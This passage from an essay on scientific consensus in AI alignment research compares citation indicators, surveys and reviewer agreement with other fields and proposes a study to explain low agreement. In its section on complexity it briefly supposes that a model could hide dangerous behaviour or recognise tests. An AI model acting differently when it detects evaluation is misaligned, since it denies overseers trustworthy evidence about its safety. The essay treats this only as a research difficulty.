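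| Stability of vocabulary, out of eight disciplines | 1st | 6th | 4th | Unknown |
| Phrases signalling disagreement | 0.15% (all physical sciences) | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Unknown |
| Answers to specific propositions | No comparable poll | No comparable poll | 6% dissent | Measured: widely spread, in unrepresentative samples |

Alignment has a measured entry in only one row, and that row has none for physics or psychology, so no row can be used to rank all four fields. The reviewer figures are also hard to compare because they come from different procedures and statistics.

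In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0% to 27.8%, so these checks seem uncommon, though only one person coded the papers. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations or remaining risks. Neither figure measures how many of the results would replicate.

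### Counting references

Price's index is easy to calculate for a single paper. Navaie's paper, for example, is mostly conceptual. Its first two sections and the beginning of the third cite 43 dated works, 12 of them from 2021 or later, which gives an index of 28%.

The other example is an invented experimental paper, also from 2026, with 40 references. It compares its method with several recent ones and tests it on recent models, so 32 references date from 2021 or later. The index is 32/40, or 80%. The two examples show how to calculate the index, but they prove nothing about alignment.

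Navaie's index depends heavily on works from outside AI. About 15 of the 43 works cited come from philosophy, safety engineering and other fields, and all of these appeared before 2021. Without them, the index would rise from 28% (12/43) to about 43% (12/28). The paper cites Karl Popper and aviation standards because it proposes rules of evidence for alignment, so the age of those sources doesn't indicate whether alignment researchers agree with each other.

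ETO's count rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, to 4.12 times its starting level. If authors cited that literature at random and it kept growing at this rate, the expected index would be 1 − 1/4.12, or 76%, which is the baseline for comparison. This baseline, too, depends heavily on the choice of corpus.

| Literature | Growth or count | Expected index |
|---|---|---|
| All safety articles, 2018–2023 | Up 312% | 76% |
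| Articles with American authors, 2019–2024 | Up 66% | 40% |
| Articles with Chinese authors, 2019–2024 | Up 365% | 78% |
| Conference papers, 2019–2025 | 1,294 of 1,329 from 2021 or later | 97% |

The conference figure is too high because the dataset starts in 2019. If 200 earlier papers belonged to the same literature, the figure would fall to 85%.

Against the 76% baseline, the invented experimental paper cites a recent work about 1.3 times as often as an older one, and Navaie cites a recent work about an eighth as often. The experimental paper's index of 80% is at the top of Price's estimate for a field that is all research front, but it shows only a slight preference for recent work against the 76% baseline and a preference for older work against the conference baseline.

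### Recent references and divided answers

If a full count confirmed that alignment papers mostly cite recent work, Price's index would place the field near physics, while the surveys would place it among the soft sciences. These results probably conflict less than they seem to, because the field's growth could explain most or all of its tendency to cite recent work. Also, most of the survey questions were about the research frontier, where Cole found about as much disagreement among natural scientists as among social scientists, and some were about systems that nobody has built yet.

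Researchers may also agree on methods without agreeing on conclusions, as economists seem to do. Berg's respondents had a fairly clear collective ranking of research directions even though they doubted that the field was on track. This widely shared doubt would count as high consensus in a poll, but as a sign of an immature field in Kuhn's terms.

There are at least four ways to explain low agreement in alignment, and they don't exclude each other.

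**The field is young.** Navaie traces alignment as a separate research agenda to work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2011 and 2014. The three conferences in the LessWrong post accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. Geneticists needed about two decades to settle their foundations, so disagreement among alignment researchers after a similar period would not be surprising. But nobody has asked the same researchers the same questions over several years, so there is no evidence that their views are converging. New researchers joining the field could also keep average agreement low. The share of safety papers with a link to an established safety organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 checked in 2026.

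**The subject is complex and keeps changing.** Morgan's group could study the same species of fly for years, while alignment researchers regularly get new models, and a result for one model may not hold for the next. Navaie adds that alignment researchers have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, and that a model might hide such behaviour during a test. If a model passes every test, one researcher could conclude that it is safe and another that it may have recognised the tests. More tests of the same kind won't settle their dispute. The safety leaders disagreed in much this way. Some thought that the worrying signs in recent models had largely been dealt with, while others thought that current models are still misaligned. The difficulty of ruling out hidden behaviour is a good reason to expect lasting disagreement, but it could disappear if researchers found a reliable way to read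 a model's aims from its internal workings.

**Alignment is an applied field.** Fanelli found no clear gradient in positive results among applied disciplines, so that indicator may not help much here. Navaie compares alignment with aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where regulators demand strong evidence of safety. But being applied doesn't explain disagreement well, since aviation engineers share precise standards. They can base those standards on records of past failures, while alignment researchers mostly lack such records for the catastrophes that concern them.

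**AI alignment is several fields.** This reading has the most direct evidence. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of those matched both safety and ethics keywords. In a network of authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure would have been about half if authors who had used only safety or only ethics vocabulary had paired up at random.

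The division is less sharp than this suggests, because just over half of the authors in the network had used both vocabularies. Co-authorship also measures collaboration rather than agreement. And a division between safety and ethics can't explain disagreement within alignment, which has its own groups. One commenter on the leaders' survey named five clusters that the summit might have underrepresented, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. As in physics, though, the number of groups matters less than whether they share a core.

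### A study that could separate the explanations

A small team could test these readings with mostly public data:

1. **Build the corpus in four parts.** The team would draw 250 documents each from conference papers, preprints, forum posts and company reports, all from 2021 to 2026. Two people would apply a written definition of alignment to every candidate, and the team would merge different versions of the same paper. Links in forum posts would count as references.
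2. **Calculate the indicators for each part and subfield.** These would include Price's index, with a baseline from the measured share of recent documents, and shared references. Following *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, the team would compare documents published at nearly the same time. It would also allow for the number of references and for triangles, since two papers that each share references with a third are more likely to share some with each other.
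3. **Choose comparison fields with similar growth.** Candidates are gravitational-wave astronomy after the first detection in 2015, and research on the psychology and economics of the pandemic after 2020. Another fast-growing topic within machine learning would help separate alignment from the customs of its conferences. The team would keep only fields whose share of recent papers was close to alignment's.
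4. **Compare reviewers.** The conference ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. The team could therefore measure whether reviewers agree less about alignment submissions than about others from the same year, using the same rating scale.
5. **Survey a random sample of authors.** If the team invited 300 authors and 30% replied, the margin of error for an even split would be about 10 percentage points. Each person would answer the same 30 propositions, ten of them chosen as settled, ten as disputed and ten as new, and predict how colleagues would answer. Authors in the comparison fields would get an equivalent mixture. The team would repeat the survey every two years.

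The analysis should separate references to tools from other references and record how authors used language models. It should also put papers by AI agents that started from the same survey in a separate group, because the survey alone could lead them to share many references. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, four AI agents compile a survey of earlier methods, then five others read it and write short papers about their own ideas.

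Navaie has registered a protocol for two coders to code at least 30 alignment papers from four subfields. The larger study could use the same approach and publish its predictions before collecting data.

| Reading | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Young | People who answer the survey repeatedly agree more each time, especially on the original propositions | Agreement stays flat while it rises in equally young comparison fields |
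| Complex and changing | Researchers settle claims about one fixed model but keep disagreeing about new models | Disputes about fixed and new models last equally long |
| Applied | Alignment resembles applied comparison fields and differs from pure ones with similar growth | Its theoretical and applied parts have the same values |
| Several fields | Agreement is much higher within subfields than across the whole corpus | Researchers disagree as much within subfields as between them |

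The survey could measure the last difference by separating the variance of the answers within subfields from the variance between them. Suppose two equally large subfields give average scores of 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation within each is 0.6. The variance within subfields is 0.36 and the variance between them is 1, so differences between the subfields account for 74% of the total. If both subfields averaged 3 and had a standard deviation of 1.17, the total variance would be almost the same, but all of it would be within subfields.
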